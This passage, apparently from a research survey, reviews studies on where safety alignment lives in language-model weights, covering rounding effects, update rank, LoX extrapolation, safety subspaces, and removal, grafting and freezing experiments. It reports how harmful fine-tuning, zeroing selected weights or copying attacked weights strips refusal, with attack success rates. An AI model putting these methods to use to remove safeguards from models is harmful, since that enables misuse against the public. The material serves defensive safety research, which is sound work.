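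Weight changes too small to survive rounding to bf16 can still alter what a model does. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) took a single training step on 64 logic puzzles with a learning rate of 0.000001. With 32-bit weights, the model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.84. With weights rounded to bf16, it was still 0.19 after three steps. This result is a problem for ranking weights by how much they changed. The experiment used an Adam-type optimizer, which moves almost every weight by the same amount on its first step. If this was the first step of training, as the setup suggests, the model's behaviour changed a lot while the sizes of the weight changes barely differed. The task was solving puzzles, however, and nobody has reported the same experiment for refusal.

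*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the sparsity again with a test designed for bfloat16. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together than that for weights below about 0.002, so their method missed some real changes in the small weights, where a small update is most likely to alter the stored value. The corrected test gave lower sparsity for some models, but reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6% to 18.8%). In Klear-Reasoner, an 8-billion-parameter model, the supervised stage left 0.6% unchanged and the reinforcement learning that followed left 69.5%.

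When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that it mostly disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits, but they argue that rounding amplifies the pattern without fully explaining it. If training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, small steps in a consistent direction eventually cross the gap to the next bfloat16 value. A weight that looks unchanged after thousands of steps must therefore have received steps that were tiny or that cancelled out. Both accounts seem correct but incomplete. "Unchanged" in a bfloat16 comparison means that a weight's total movement was less than about 0.2% to 0.4% of its own size, which is informative about training, but much less so than no movement at all would be.

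Rounding also distorts a ranking of weights by plain change. A weight of about 1.1 that moves by 0.003 scores zero, while a weight of 0.01 that moves by 0.0001 gets a positive score, although the first moved thirty times as far. This should matter little for the top 5% of a full alignment update, because supervised fine-tuning changes nearly all weights by more than the rounding gap, but it matters a good deal when a researcher tries to isolate safety by subtracting two late checkpoints. In the sparsest pair that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, only 4% of the weights registered as changed, so a 5% mask would have to include weights with a measured change at or near zero.

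### Whether the changed weights reflect the lesson

If the weights that change most store what the model learned, then learning different things should change different weights. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by training the same model with DPO several times. When they varied only the random seed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other. When they varied the training data, 67.1% of the weights in the smaller changed set also belonged to the larger one. The overlap expected by chance was 36.7% in both cases. Changing the data therefore affected which weights changed no more than changing the seed did. Even when seed, data and algorithm all differed, the overlap was more than twice that expected by chance.

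Mukherjee and colleagues take the overlap as a sign of a partly reusable subnetwork inside the starting model. Rounding could explain at least some of it. Small weights are the most likely to show a change after rounding, and two runs from the same model start with the same small weights, so their lists of changed weights would overlap even if the underlying changes had nothing in common. The chance baseline does not correct for this because it treats all weights as equally likely to change.

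Zhu and colleagues found a similar overlap across five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In a typical matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns early in training, and these stripes persisted. Small weights changed more often than expected by chance. "Principal" weights, which are the largest entries in an approximation of the matrix that keeps only its strongest directions, changed less often. Training with DPO and a related preference method also tended not to change the principal weights.

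To test whether the starting model influences which weights change, researchers rotated the internal coordinates of one layer in a way that left the model's outputs the same, then trained the model again. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in that layer but stayed high in the others. Rotation also changes which entries are small, so this experiment does not separate the influence of the model's structure from the effect of rounding. Under either explanation, where the visible changes occur depends heavily on the starting model and only partly on what the training taught, so a weight may rank highly because it was small or because of its position in the model.

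Zhu and colleagues also trained with parts of the network frozen. Training about 70% of the weights, including the small ones but not large principal ones, closely matched full training. Training only the principal half did worst. So which weights are frozen can greatly affect how fast a model learns mathematics, at least under reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning attacks usually use supervised training, which by the same measurements does change the principal weights.

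### How many directions the change spans

A count of changed weights treats each entry of a matrix separately. The alternative is to look for patterns across the whole matrix. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix, including an alignment update ΔW, as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern (v) in the layer's input and adds one pattern (u) to the layer's output, with strength σ. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest, and researchers call the first few the top directions. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with nonzero strength.

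An update can be sparse without having low rank, or have low rank without being sparse. If training changed every entry on the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and nothing else, it would change about 0.02% of the entries, but the update would have the full rank of 4,096. If training added the same number to every entry, the update would have rank one. Mukherjee and colleagues found that their sparse updates had between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, which rules out the idea that training always moves a matrix along only a few directions.

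However, rank counts a piece of negligible strength the same as a strong one. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) shows that the same update can look almost random at one strength cutoff and clearly structured at another. In a supervised update to the small model SmolLM2-360M, 95% of the pieces were at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest one, close to the 99.6% found in pure random noise. Only 46% were at least a tenth as strong, compared with 96% for noise. Rounding errors scattered over a matrix would also raise its rank.

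A direction's strength in an update does not determine its effect on the model's behavior. Cai and colleagues took models trained by reinforcement learning, kept only the strongest direction in each matrix's update, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the starting model. The resulting models averaged about 99% of the fully trained models' reasoning accuracy. A single direction was not enough after supervised fine-tuning or distillation. An update can therefore have nearly full rank while a few directions account for most of its effect on performance, although this evidence concerns mathematics and not refusal.

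### Strengthening the top directions

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of concentration in safety. They trained their own aligned models from Llama-2-7B, using DPO on between 22,500 and 65,600 examples from a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. This gave them the exact alignment update for each model.

Their main measure is the share of an update that lies in the top k directions of the alignment update:

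R = ‖U_k U_kᵀ M‖ / ‖M‖

Here U_k holds the first k output patterns, multiplying by U_k U_kᵀ keeps only the part of M that lies along them, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squares of all entries. M is the alignment update before fine-tuning, and the alignment update plus the fine-tuning changes afterwards. Fine-tuning the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, always lowered R. R tended to fall least in the models that kept most of their safety, which were the ones aligned with more data. The attack success rate after fine-tuning was 33% with the least alignment data and 15% with the most. The paper's main results give 47% and 11% for the same amounts of alignment data and the same fine-tuning dataset, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

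Perin and colleagues interpret the fall in R as erosion of the safety directions, but R can also fall when fine-tuning leaves those directions alone. Suppose the alignment update has a part of size 3 inside the top directions and a part of size 4 outside them, so its total size is 5 and R is 0.6. If fine-tuning then adds a change of size 12 perpendicular to both parts, the total size becomes 13 and R drops to 0.23, although the part inside the top directions is unchanged. R does correlate with safety in their data, but a drop in R can come from shrinking the part inside the top directions, from adding change outside them, or from both.

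Another step in their method gives more direct evidence. They added only the strongest directions of the alignment update to the base model, increasing the number until the attack success rate came within one percentage point of the aligned model's. For the Llama-2 model aligned with the most data, six directions per matrix were enough. Six directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can be described with about 49,000 numbers, or 0.3% of its 16.8 million entries, so on this test the refusal that DPO had taught was very compact.

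LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, exaggerates these directions before anyone attacks the model:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + α · U_k U_kᵀ ΔW_align

With k = 6 and α = 1.25, the top six directions become 2.25 times as strong, and the rest of the update stays the same. The method needs no training and no control over later fine-tuning, so a developer can apply it before releasing the weights, which is not possible with a freeze. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 harmful prompts after each kind of fine-tuning, for Llama-2-7B aligned with 65,600 examples.

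| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

The model still learned mathematics almost as well, with 36.5% accuracy on GSM8K against 37.1% without LoX. The protection was less dependable on other models. For the Llama-2 model aligned with 22,500 examples, LoX raised the success rate of the "obedient agent" attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. On two versions of Mistral-7B, it cut that rate from 48.3% to 16% and from 36.6% to 3.3%, but reduced the damage from Alpaca only from 80% to 77% and from 69% to 66%. Training on GSM8K with a higher learning rate also removed the protection.

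Perin and colleagues then varied how many directions they strengthened. The best results always came from a limited number, though not always six. Against the "obedient agent" attack, strengthening 100 directions cut the success rate to 7.3%. Strengthening the entire update made the model produce nonsense sooner. Every version included the top directions, so the comparison shows that adding the weaker ones does not help, but it does not test the top directions against random ones of equal size. Their explanation is that the aligned model sits in a narrow safe region of weight space and that LoX moves it further from the edge. If so, an attacker who trains for longer can still cross the edge, and the top directions may just be an efficient way to move a model away from it.

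### Whether the top directions are specific to safety

Several defences assume that the alignment update identifies directions specific to safety. Two of them, Safe LoRA and *AsFT*, use the update to filter what a user's fine-tuning may change. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* on five models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of two aligned versions. The first was the released aligned model. They trained the second from the base model using only safe answers to prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, so that its update would include less general instruction following.

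They then fine-tuned these models on 20,000 mathematics problems, as a useful task, and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. They measured usefulness by GSM8K accuracy, and GPT-4o-mini graded answers to harmful prompts from 1 (least harmful) to 5. If the top directions of the alignment update were specific to safety, fine-tuning on harmful examples should use them more than fine-tuning on mathematics does.

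The main experiment kept only the part of each fine-tuning update that lay along the top directions of the alignment update, and added that part back to the aligned model. One control used the same number of directions picked at random from the alignment update, and the other used the top directions of a random matrix. A freezing experiment needs corresponding matched controls.

Harmful and useful updates were spread evenly over the directions. Keeping half the directions kept about half of an update's squared size, whether those were the top directions or random ones, and whether the data were harmful or not. The effects on behaviour were less even. The part of a mathematics update that lay along the top directions improved accuracy more than a random part of equal size, and the same part of a harmful update made the model more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has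 a large effect along the top directions. They found the same pattern with the update from training on safe answers only.

A more realistic test used a mix of 20% harmful examples and 80% mathematics. Each cell of the table gives GSM8K accuracy and then harmfulness after keeping only the part of the resulting update that lay along half of the directions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Top half | Random half of the same directions | Half from a random matrix | Whole update |
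|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47, 1.55 | 0.55, 1.80 | 0.53, 1.63 | 0.52, 1.68 | 0.60, 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61, 1.47 | 0.65, 1.69 | 0.64, 1.62 | 0.64, 1.57 | 0.73, 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74, 1.30 | 0.75, 1.60 | 0.76, 1.46 | 0.75, 1.48 | 0.81, 1.96 |

In the two smaller models, the top half carried somewhat more of both the usefulness and the harm. In the largest, it carried more of the harm but no more of the usefulness, as expected if those directions were partly specific to safety. But the differences are small, and keeping 99% of the directions in Qwen2.5-7B puzzlingly gave a harmfulness of only 1.63 to 1.67, compared with 1.96 for the whole update. A gap of a tenth of a point between two columns is therefore weak evidence.

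A filtering defence would do the opposite and remove the part of the mixed update that lies along the top directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also tried this, and harmfulness and accuracy fell together as they removed more directions. Removing the top directions was a worse defence than removing random ones, because it lowered accuracy more while reducing harmfulness at a similar rate.

There might still be a safety subspace somewhere other than in the top directions of the alignment update. To look for one, they compared the dominant directions of different updates with each other. If Q_V and Q_W hold the dominant directions of two updates, k_V and k_W in number, the overlap is

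‖Q_Vᵀ Q_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W),

which is 0 when the two sets are perpendicular and 1 when they span the same space. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning push refusal in opposite ways, so one would expect them to share directions. All pairs overlapped more than chance predicts, but the largest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and mathematics. One possible reason is that both of these started from the same aligned model and used a similar procedure, while the vendor's alignment training was a different and much larger operation. That would not explain the result for the models trained on safe answers, where the safety update overlapped more with mathematics than with harmful fine-tuning.

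The findings held for individual layers and when the safety training used DPO. The models' internal activity was not consistently more similar between two sets of harmful prompts than between harmful prompts and mathematics problems. These tests cover only linear subspaces, meaning sets of directions that one can isolate by projection, so they could miss a more complicated kind of separation.

### How both results can hold

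LoX and the subspace study test different properties, so their findings are compatible. Perin and colleagues show that a few directions are enough to restore refusal in their models, and that strengthening them often makes refusal harder to remove. Ponkshe and colleagues show that such directions are not specific to refusal. Directions can be enough to restore refusal even if they mostly affect other behavior.

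The two methods also treat the sign of a change differently. LoX moves the weights further in the direction that alignment training moved them. A projection keeps movement along a direction regardless of sign, so it keeps updates that undo alignment as well as updates that reinforce it. The overlap measure also ignores sign. Moving one way along a direction could therefore favour refusal and moving the other way could favour compliance, but the subspace study would show only that many kinds of training move along it.

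The models also differ. Perin and colleagues aligned a base model in a single DPO stage with at most 65,600 examples, and six directions were enough. Ponkshe and colleagues mostly used commercial models, whose alignment updates contain everything the vendor taught, and the smallest set they tested was 1% of the directions, or about 40 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Refusal could occupy only a few directions in Perin's model but be more entangled with other behavior in the commercial ones. Running the six-direction test on the released Llama and Qwen models would check this.

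Neither study ranks or freezes individual weights. A few directions can still involve almost every weight in a matrix, and Kim and colleagues argue that this is true of safety. Ranking weights by plain change will find a direction only if a few large entries dominate its u and v. If the entries are all of similar size, the top 5% of weights is close to an arbitrary sample.

If the entries of an alignment update follow a bell curve, the 5% that changed most account for about 28% of the squared change. If those weights are frozen, an attacker can still reverse the other 72%. Whether that is enough to remove refusal depends on what the frozen weights do when the model runs, which can't be determined from the update alone.

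## Tests that remove or transplant the top-ranked weights

Researchers can learn what a set of weights does by altering those weights in a trained model, without further training, and counting refusals. A removal test disables the selected weights in the aligned model, usually by setting them to zero. If the model stops refusing, it needed those weights to refuse. A grafting test copies the selected weights from one model into another. If the aligned model stops refusing after it receives weights from an attacked model, changing those weights is enough to end refusal.

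A set of weights can pass the removal test and fail the transplant test, or the reverse. Suppose either of two groups of weights, A or B, is enough to make a model refuse harmful requests. Removing A doesn't stop the refusals because B still works, so A looks unnecessary, yet copying A into a model with neither group would make it refuse. If refusal instead requires both groups, removing A ends refusal, but copying A alone into a model with neither group would not produce it.

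The first case may be common. *SafeEvo* (2026) follows refusal circuits, the groups of connected components that produce a refusal, through the supervised safety training of Llama-3-8B. It concludes that a model has several working refusal circuits that share only some components. It also describes refusal circuits in base models, before any safety training.

Setting a weight to zero removes its pretrained value along with the change made by alignment training. If a weight was 0.500 in the base model and is 0.520 in the aligned model, undoing alignment training would return it to 0.500, not to zero. A removal test can therefore identify weights that refusal depends on, but it cannot show whether alignment training made them matter.

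### Removing the top safety weights

Wei and colleagues ran removal tests on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat. They scored the weights using refusals to 420 harmful instructions and tested the altered models on another 100 from the same dataset, AdvBench. They gave the model each instruction in three ways: plainly, with an adversarial suffix (a string of text optimized to break refusal), and with altered sampling settings. They counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. They measured general ability by average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, on which the intact 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.58.

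Removing the weights with the highest SNIP or Wanda safety scores ended refusal, but it also cut accuracy across six tests to about 0.35. Three of the tests offer two answers and the other three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. The model had therefore lost almost everything these tests measure. A model in that state may produce no refusal phrases because it no longer writes coherent sentences, and a check for those phrases would count its output as compliance. The result shows that the model needs its top-ranked weights, but it is poor evidence that refusal in particular depends on them.

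The set difference, which discards weights that also rank highly on ordinary instructions, gave a more specific result. Removing the weights left after this filtering, less than 3% of the total, brought the attack success rate close to 1 in all three settings and kept accuracy above 0.5. An accuracy of 0.5 is still a real loss, because it is only about 60% of the way from guessing to the intact model's score. With a suffix or altered sampling, removing less than 1% of the weights was enough, and accuracy stayed above 0.53. These figures are the best trade-offs from a search over many pairs of thresholds, so an arbitrary pair would do worse.

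Wei and colleagues also removed directions instead of single weights. They recorded what each matrix W produced while the model wrote refusals, and used singular value decomposition to find the strongest patterns in that output. They did the same for ordinary instructions, then subtracted from W the matrix

ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W.

Here Π_s keeps the part of the output that lies along the top safety directions, and I − Π_u removes the part along the top utility directions. Removing the top six safety directions, except where they overlapped with the top 96 utility directions, left accuracy at 0.58. The attack success rate rose to 0.71 on plain requests, 0.97 with a suffix and 0.91 with altered sampling. Without the exception for utility directions, removing only the strongest safety direction lowered accuracy to 0.38.

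Perin and colleagues also needed six directions per matrix to restore refusal in one of their Llama-2 models. The match may be a coincidence, because their directions came from the alignment update, while these come from the output of the whole matrix.

In Llama-2-7B-chat, safety and general ability overlap less in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the part of each layer that processes each token separately, than in the attention part. Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights for refusal in each matrix with the top 5% for ordinary instructions. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random 5% sets would score about 0.026. The top 100 directions also overlapped less in the MLP than in attention. Refusal may therefore be easier to isolate in the MLP.

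Their paper also shows why removal tests need controls. Removing a random 10% of the weights reduced accuracy to below 0.5 and noticeably weakened refusal. Removing the weights with the lowest safety scores did neither, and made the model slightly more resistant to altered sampling. Since general damage can weaken refusal, a low refusal rate after removal is weak evidence of where refusal is stored unless removing a random set of the same size leaves refusal intact.

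Another comparison involved attention heads, the units that make up the attention part. A simple classifier using the activity of a single head could usually distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, with accuracy above 0.95 for more than half of the heads. But for the same loss of refusal, removing the most predictive heads reduced general ability more than removing the set difference did. A head's activity can indicate that a request is harmful even if refusal does not depend on that head.

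### Smaller sets and stronger controls

Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, repeated the removal test on Llama-2-7B-chat to find which parts of a model stored on a phone would be most exposed to memory faults. They used Wanda scores and the same kind of set difference, but removed weights only from certain matrices. The down-projection is the last matrix in the MLP, and the output projection is the last in the attention block. The intact model scored 52.2% on their test of general ability.

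| Where they removed weights | Share of all weights | General ability | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output projection alone | 0.04% | 52.0% | 20% | 14% |
| Down-projection alone | 0.19% | 51.6% | 53% | 56% |
| Both of these projections | 0.23% | 51.3% | 58% | 60% |
| Every MLP matrix | 1.87% | 49.7% | 86% | 94% |
| Every matrix in the network | 2.95% | 47.1% | 91% | 97% |

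The paper describes the down-projection as the most safety-sensitive component. But the down-projection's mask had almost five times as many weights as the output projection's, so the table doesn't show that a weight in one matters more than a weight in the other. Even 0.19% of this model is about 13 million weights. The paper also uses a phrase list for scoring and leaves comparisons with random masks and masks based on weight size to future work.

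Another of Karamat and Chamon's experiments is closer to ranking by plain change. They computed the change ΔW that removes safety directions from every matrix, ranked its entries by absolute size and applied only the largest. The full change gave an attack success rate of 87% on plain requests, compared with 71% for the largest 10% of entries, 36% for the largest 1% and 20% for the largest 0.1%. The largest tenth of a change's entries can therefore preserve much of its effect on refusal. However, they built this change specifically to remove refusal, and an alignment update is less specific.

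Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough controls, in a study of the opposite behaviour, compliance. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, they looked for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once its refusal has been bypassed. They scored weights with SNIP but kept the sign of weight times gradient, which separates weights that support a harmful answer from those that suppress it. From the top-ranked supporting weights, they excluded those that also ranked highly for ordinary instructions. They then removed the remaining set, which was only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

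To check that the models had lost the ability to answer and were not just refusing more, Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a harmful reply. On requests from the dataset they used to choose their settings, removing the weights cut the average harmfulness score by 82% in Llama and by 91% and 95% in the Qwen models. Accuracy on trivia questions fell by at most 0.05. The drop in harmfulness was smaller on a separate set of requests, where Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35.

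As a control, they removed random weights that matched the selected ones in size and in number per matrix. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. In another control, they kept the top-ranked weights and removed the same number ranked just below them. This also reduced harmfulness, but by less, so the ranking is informative near the top but has no sharp cutoff. When they selected weights for factual knowledge, removing them impaired both factual recall and the ability to give harmful answers, so the method does not isolate every ability it is applied to.

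Orgad and colleagues conclude that the selected weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights and sets the rest to zero stops working. The weights are also necessary only in the network as it stands, since fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples after removal largely restored harmful answers. Some of these answers, however, imitated the form of a harmful answer without its substance.

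Alignment training seems to have made these weights easier to isolate. Removing them could cut harmfulness by 92% in the aligned Llama model but by only 48% in its base model, with the opening words supplied and a loss of at most 0.05 in trivia accuracy. In Olmo 3, with refusal disabled and a permitted loss of 0.10, the reduction was 39% after supervised fine-tuning and 94% after preference training. Latif and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning produced almost all of this model family's gain in refusal, so the later stages may have reorganized how the model produces harmful text without making it refuse more often. Orgad and colleagues note that they cannot fully separate the effect of safety training from that of additional training in general. If safety training did cause the change, some of the safety-related part of an alignment update is unrelated to refusal, and a test that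 counts only refusals would miss it.

### Different masks for the same behaviour

If refusal depended on one definite set of weights, any good method should find roughly that set. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal first with Wei and colleagues' method, which scores weights on the model's refusals. They then used their own method, which scores weights on harmful answers and removes those that suppress such answers most strongly. The first method removed about 2,600 times as many weights as the second. The table gives the refusal rate, accuracy on trivia questions, and a judge model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the model explained why a request was harmful.

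| Model | Weights removed | Refusal rate | Trivia accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.85 | 0.68 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Larger mask | 0.11 | 0.63 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Smaller mask | 0.06 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 1.00 | 0.69 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Larger mask | 0.19 | 0.64 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Smaller mask | 0.04 | 0.69 | 3.7 |

Either mask nearly ended refusal, and Orgad and colleagues report an overlap of 0.02% between them in Llama. What this figure means depends on how they measured overlap. Elsewhere in the paper they use the Jaccard index, which could not exceed about 0.04% for two sets of such different sizes, so an index of 0.02% would mean that about half of the smaller mask lies inside the larger one. If 0.02% is instead the share of the smaller mask that lies inside the larger one, the two are almost separate. In both cases,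 most of the larger mask was unnecessary for ending refusal, because a mask with far fewer weights reduced refusal at least as much.

A search by layer gave a similar result. Orgad and colleagues applied the larger kind of mask only within a run of consecutive layers. In all three models, applying it to between five and seven layers, or 11% to 16% of the network, reproduced the effect of the full mask. In Llama, removing the selected weights from five of the 32 layers gave a harmfulness score of 0.72, compared with 0.69 when they were removed from all the layers. The weights selected outside those layers may influence refusal, but removing them as well adds nothing. A large mask in a freezing experiment can therefore include many weights that don't matter along with those that do, so its size is no guide to how many weights refusal depends on.

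The last column of the table shows damage that ordinary ability tests would miss. With the weights in the larger mask removed, Qwen still answered trivia questions fairly well, but its explanations of harm were often wrong. For example, one response objected to a request about pirating software on the grounds that the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. So the weights in the mask did more than produce refusals, even though a set difference had already excluded those most important for ordinary instructions.

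### Copying attacked weights into the aligned model

Poppi and colleagues tested whether changing a subset of weights is enough to stop a model from refusing harmful prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples in one language, then copied selected weights from each fine-tuned model into its aligned original. They measured the violation rate, the share of harmful prompts whose replies two judge models both rated harmful.

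One test ranked the weights by plain change, SNIP and SIL (change times gradient), then copied a growing fraction of the top-ranked weights. Violation rates rose with the fraction copied under all three scores. SIL needed the fewest weights to come close to the violation rate of the fully attacked model, at about 20%.

This comparison tests plain change only for ranking weights in an attack update, whereas the hypothesis uses the alignment update to locate safety. The weights that an attack changes most are not necessarily the ones that alignment training changed most.

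The two updates also come from very different training runs. The attack used AdamW for at most 25 steps, with the learning rate rising gradually over the first ten. With AdamW, plain change is unlikely to identify the important weights after so short a run. Alignment training is far longer and uses more varied data, so plain change could identify them better or worse there.

The grafting test also lacks an important control. Poppi and colleagues compared three ways of choosing weights but did not include a random 20%. Copying any large part of an attack update might weaken refusal somewhat, so without a random baseline it is hard to tell how much the choice of weights contributed. The researchers did find that a comparison model based on benign data stayed safe.

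The copied weights reproduced side effects of the attack as well as the loss of refusal. On a translated test of general knowledge, Qwen's score in Bengali fell from 50.5 to 42.0 after the English attack. The grafted model, which received only the 20% of changes that SIL selected, also scored 42.0. The English score rose slightly in both cases.

### Overlap across languages

An attack in one language also ended refusal in others, and Poppi and colleagues wanted to know whether the same weights were responsible. For each attacked model, they computed one SIL mask per language from harmful examples in five languages. Each mask held 20% of the weights, and they measured what share of one mask also appeared in another. The benign column gives the overlap with a mask computed from ordinary instructions in the language of the attack.

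| Model and language of attack | Overlap with each other language | Shared by all five languages | Benign mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, English | 61.5–90.5% | 45.8% | 36.2% | 20% |
| Qwen-2, Italian | 54.3–83.4% | 44.2% | 36.1% | 20% |
| Qwen-2, Chinese | 50.4–84.6% | 40.7% | 36.9% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1, English | 98.9% | 97.9% | 49.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1, French | 67.2–69.3% | 59.5% | 52.7% | 20% |
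| Llama-3.1, Hindi | 66.7–71.2% | 57.0% | 50.8% | 20% |

The random baseline makes the overlap look more impressive than it is. All the masks for one attacked model use the same attack update and differ only in their gradients, so a weight that changed a lot tends to score highly in every language. The benign mask uses that update too, and it overlaps with the harmful masks by 36% to 53%, well above the 20% expected by chance. The gap between the benign column and the language columns is a fairer measure of what harmful examples share, and it is large for most pairs of languages.

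Part of the remaining gap may reflect subject matter shared between languages. The harmful examples in the different languages were translations of one English dataset, while the benign mask came from different material. Comparing masks from the same benign examples in English and Italian would show how much overlap translation produces without harmful content.

Copying only the shared weights gives more direct evidence that they matter. In the Qwen model attacked in English, the weights that appear in all five masks make up about 9% of the network. Copying them into the aligned model raised the violation rate on English prompts from 0% to 31.7%, compared with 50.8% after the full attack. Across the five languages, the copied weights produced 37% to 67% of the full attack's increase in violation rate.

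Poppi and colleagues then copied the shared weights from their Llama experiments into a version of Llama-3.1 that other developers had trained further on Turkish instructions. Its violation rate rose from 0.9% to 25.7% in English and from 2.9% to 19.4% in Turkish, which had not been used to choose the weights. The copied values thus still made the model less safe after further training had changed the rest of the network, at least for this kind of training.

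### Copying aligned weights into an unaligned model

The studies so far disable weights or copy them from an attacked model. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, came closer to testing the alignment update itself. They copied weights from a safety-trained model into the matching model without that training and counted how many refusals transferred. Their main pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is a reasoning model rather than strictly a base model. This helps because the two differ by training on about 15,000 safety examples, so most of the difference between them should concern safety rather than general instruction following.

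In the largest test, Zong and colleagues used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. Copying all of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model should therefore give about 100 refusals, and copying no weights should give none.

| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
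| All MLP matrices | 61 | 33 |
| All attention matrices | 8 | 2 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP of the best four-layer block | 13 | 1 |

Zong and colleagues conclude that the MLP carries most of the transferable refusal. However, the MLP matrices in this architecture have about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices, and they produced between seven and eight times as many refusals. The result is consistent with refusal being either concentrated in the MLP or spread roughly evenly over all the weights. Copying equal numbers of MLP and attention weights would distinguish between the two explanations.

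The parts also depend on each other. Separately, the two halves of the network transferred 24 and 44 refusals, which cover at most 68 prompts, so at least 32 prompts drew a refusal only when changes from both halves were present. By the same arithmetic, at least 31 prompts required both MLP and attention weights, ignoring any effect of the few small components outside these matrices. A score that treats each weight separately cannot capture this dependence.

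Adding more of the alignment update sometimes reduced refusals. When Zong and colleagues added the MLP blocks one at a time, choosing the most helpful remaining block at each step, refusals rose to 64 with six of the seven blocks and then fell to 61 with all seven. The difference of three is small, but refusals also fell during five of six searches on smaller sets of 30 prompts. In one of these searches, they fell from 8 to 4 when the researchers added the seventh of eight blocks.

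The claim about location is less secure. Layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of prompts, but in the second pair, built on Llama-3.1-8B, no single block transferred more than 2 refusals out of 30. On one set of prompts in that pair, every block scored zero, so a tie-breaking rule based on other safe replies decided the order. On the same prompts in the main pair, layers 8 to 11 tied with four other blocks.

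Whole matrices and blocks are much coarser than a mask of single weights, and Zong and colleagues did not rank anything by how far it had changed. Perin and colleagues ran the other close test of the alignment update, restoring refusal in a base model with six directions per matrix, but they ranked directions, not weights. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an aligned model still refuses after the single weights that changed most are restored to their base values.

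That test would need two controls. The first would restore a random 5% of the weights instead of the top 5%. This is not enough alone, because the top-ranked weights moved furthest by definition, so restoring them undoes more of the update. The second would restore enough random weights to undo about as much of the update as restoring the top 5% does. For a bell-curve update, that is a random 28% of the weights, because the top 5% hold about 28% of the squared change. If restoring the top 5% ended refusal and restoring the random 28% did not, the position of the largest changes would matter, not just their total size. If both ended refusal equally often, ranking by plain change would have identified nothing more specific than a large share of the update.

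## Freezing the top-ranked weights during an attack

A freezing experiment tests whether protecting certain weights would keep a model safe. A removal test can't establish this because it only shows whether the finished model needs those weights to refuse, and an attacker can train the other weights instead.

### Design of the experiment

The experiment has six steps:

1. Score every weight of the aligned model before the attack begins.
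2. Build a mask that marks the top fraction, such as 5%.
3. Run the attack and block every update to the marked weights.
4. Subtract the aligned weights from the attacked ones, and check that every marked weight has an attack update of exactly zero.
5. Measure the attack success rate and the general ability of the attacked model.
6. Repeat with other fractions and doses, and with random masks of the same size.

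If the attacker trains a low-rank adapter BA, freezing entries of B or A cannot freeze one weight on its own, because each entry of the product depends on a whole row of B and a whole column of A. The program has to apply the mask m to the product and compute with W₀ + (1 − m) ⊙ BA.

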